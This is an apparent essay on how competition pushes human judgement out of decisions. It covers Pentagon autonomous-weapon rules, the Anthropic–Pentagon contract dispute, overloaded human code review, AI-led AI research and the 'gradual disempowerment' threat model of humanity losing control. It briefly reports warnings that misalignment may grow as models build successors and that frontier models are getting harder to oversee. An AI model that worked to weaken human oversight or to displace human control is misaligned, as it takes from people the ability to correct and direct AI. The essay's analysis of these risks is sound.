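The company loses more and more of its position by keeping a manager, even though the manager hasn't become any slower. The example assumes that only speed matters and that the manager never improves the result, whereas Northwell's radiologists clearly improved on the software. Competition threatens human judgement mainly where that judgement does more to reduce than to improve whatever customers, investors or enemies reward.

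### Human judgement in war

Deciding slowly is hardest in war. Suppose 40 drones reach a military base within a minute, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve 12, and the other 28 get through.

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers both semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous ones. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

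A person can make the judgement before the attack begins. An autonomous weapon has to finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. A commander might decide that any tank in a certain valley is a target for the next two hours, and leave the weapon to find the tanks. The commander has made a real decision and can answer for it, but nobody considers whether to attack each particular tank.

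Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the military fields it. Systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The exemption covers the base in the example, as long as nobody is aboard the drones. Relaxing the rule here is sensible because speed matters most in these attacks and a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

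The directive's weak point is the word "appropriate". If enemy weapons get faster, officials can decide that less human judgement is appropriate without revising the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the directive's ambiguities in place when it revised the 2012 version.

They are also under orders to hurry. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military that AI was a race and that "speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. The directive on autonomous weapons is a department policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive parts of it.

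A treaty could remove the pressure by binding both sides. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons when talks opened in Geneva in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks are part of a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and did not promise to make it binding. Activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say drones that can choose their own targets have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

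Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent. Governments did this for landmines in 1997, and most of the world joined the resulting treaty. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would give its members the same reason to withdraw.

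### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One supplier, Anthropic, tried to limit how the US military used its AI model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

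Anthropic refused to supply fully autonomous weapons for the time being, but might have agreed to take people out of the loop once the technology improved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier AI wasn't yet reliable enough and, without proper oversight, couldn't match the judgement of trained troops. He offered to help make the systems more reliable. By contrast, he objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values.

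At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Rivals soon took the work. Elon Musk's xAI made a deal to put its chatbot on classified systems, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. OpenAI also signed a contract, described in its *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon may not use them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI claimed that the contract locked in the current rules. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue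 in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it doesn't. If they are right, the Pentagon could weaken the restriction by loosening its own policy. OpenAI's technical limits may protect more than the wording. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices that a weapon could carry, and runs its own software to detect forbidden uses.

Competition was only part of what defeated Anthropic's refusal. On its own, it would have lost Anthropic only the military's business, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government caused the rest of the harm. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views, although the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

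In September, in a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law concerned what the company did, not why, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

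Seventeen former national security officials have warned the court that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can respond like this, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A supplier that insists on human judgement may therefore have more to fear from a powerful customer than from its competitors.

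### When output doubles

In software, people can lose their part in decisions without anybody choosing to remove them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer gave an order in June 2025 to double output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that another developer traditionally reads before they go in.

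The company reached its target after ten months. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The changes also became larger, so people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. More people were also writing code, and total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

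The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of changes before and 21% afterwards, and simply approved most of the others they reviewed. The table applies these percentages to every 1,000 changes the company used to make.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
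| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | about 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | about 990 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they hadn't become lazy. But the number of changes nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, because the company had set a target for output and none for review.

The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. Perhaps much of the old review had added little. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers also learn how a system works by reading one another's changes, and a company may not notice that it has lost this knowledge until something breaks.

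This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and it let developers choose when to start using the tools. But other developers report similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### AI that does AI research

AI companies compete on the speed of their research, so the ten-day example fits them closely. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact figure.

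Leading research takes judgement about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude's choice of next step beat a human researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% five months earlier. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Anthropic used moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn. The comparison favours Claude because it leaves out the moments when the researcher chose well. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude hadn't yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

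For now, a company can probably let people make that choice and stay competitive. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the ten-day example, a company that hasn't doubled its overall speed would trail a rival with no manager by less than 25%. At higher speeds, the gap would soon become much harder to accept.

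Mistakes could also do more harm here than in ordinary software, because each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has warned that if AI systems develop their own successors, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour the developers didn't intend) could become more frequent and less understood, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Supervisors of this research may therefore have less time to judge work that is getting harder to assess.

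### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and others consider what would happen if people lost their part in most kinds of work at once. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.
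2. AI becomes able to fill more and more of these roles, at lower cost.
3. Competition makes it expensive to keep people in them, so institutions replace people even if they would rather not.
4. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to look after them. A strike achieves little when machines do the work.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that run on AI grow rich and influence the government, which now gets its taxes from them and has less reason to resist.
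6. Eventually people can no longer change course, even if they can see what is happening.

Each replacement could look reasonable to the people who made it, as the changes in code review presumably did. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a machine with hostile goals.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many are autocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway is still a democracy with a generous welfare state after decades of oil wealth. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and these still constrain the government. This gives some hope that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, though Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil.

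*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better at important parts of most jobs, step 2 would stay incomplete and people would keep their bargaining power. However, recent progress gives little reason to count on such a stall.

A government could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would deal with the danger described in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), where people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It wouldn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because people would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

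People also hand decisions over for reasons other than competition. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks to it. Many of those users probably did so because it was convenient. They can take the tasks back as long as they remember how to do them and no employer has come to expect the faster pace.

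### Making human judgement pay

The argument that competition will disempower people assumes that human judgement always puts an institution at a disadvantage. Liability can remove that disadvantage by making companies pay for their mistakes. Suppose a human review costs $5 a case, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors without adding any. The company then pays $1,000 in reviews for each error it avoids, so review is worthwhile if an error would cost more than that in damages. A hospital's errors can easily cost more, but an online shop's rarely do. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the damages have to exceed $10,000. Liability therefore protects human review less as AI gets better, which is reasonable if the only purpose of review is to prevent errors.

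Customers can also make human judgement profitable. Some readers will look for a book with the "Human Authored" mark, and some patients will choose a clinic where a doctor makes the diagnosis. But customers can also demand fewer limits on AI, as the Pentagon did. And the people who most want a human decision often aren't the customers. Job applicants, for example, have no say in which hiring software an employer buys.

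A rule that binds every competitor works even when customers don't care. A haulage company could win business by never letting its drivers rest, but the law limits driving hours at every company, so those that obey it don't lose business to each other by letting drivers sleep. A government could also require every lender to have a person consider each refusal. Loans would cost slightly more, but no lender would fall behind for taking the time. The EU's AI Act will work partly in this way once its oversight duties apply, because they cover foreign suppliers who sell in the EU as well as European ones. Such a rule has to require more than a signature, or companies will comply with silent approvals like those of the overloaded code reviewers.

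If law can protect slow human decisions from competition, it can also protect some outright refusals of AI, as New York's school ban does for pupils. Anyone who thinks competition will defeat any such rule should also expect competition to push people out of decisions.

National law can't do this for armies or for AI companies in rival countries. That would take an international agreement. In one respect, a promise to keep people in the loop is harder to check than a promise not to build AI. Inspectors who can find a large data centre still can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for an operator's approval, because a software update could remove that step overnight. Two countries that wanted to keep human judgement in war might therefore find it easier to ban certain weapons than to agree on how people should supervise them.
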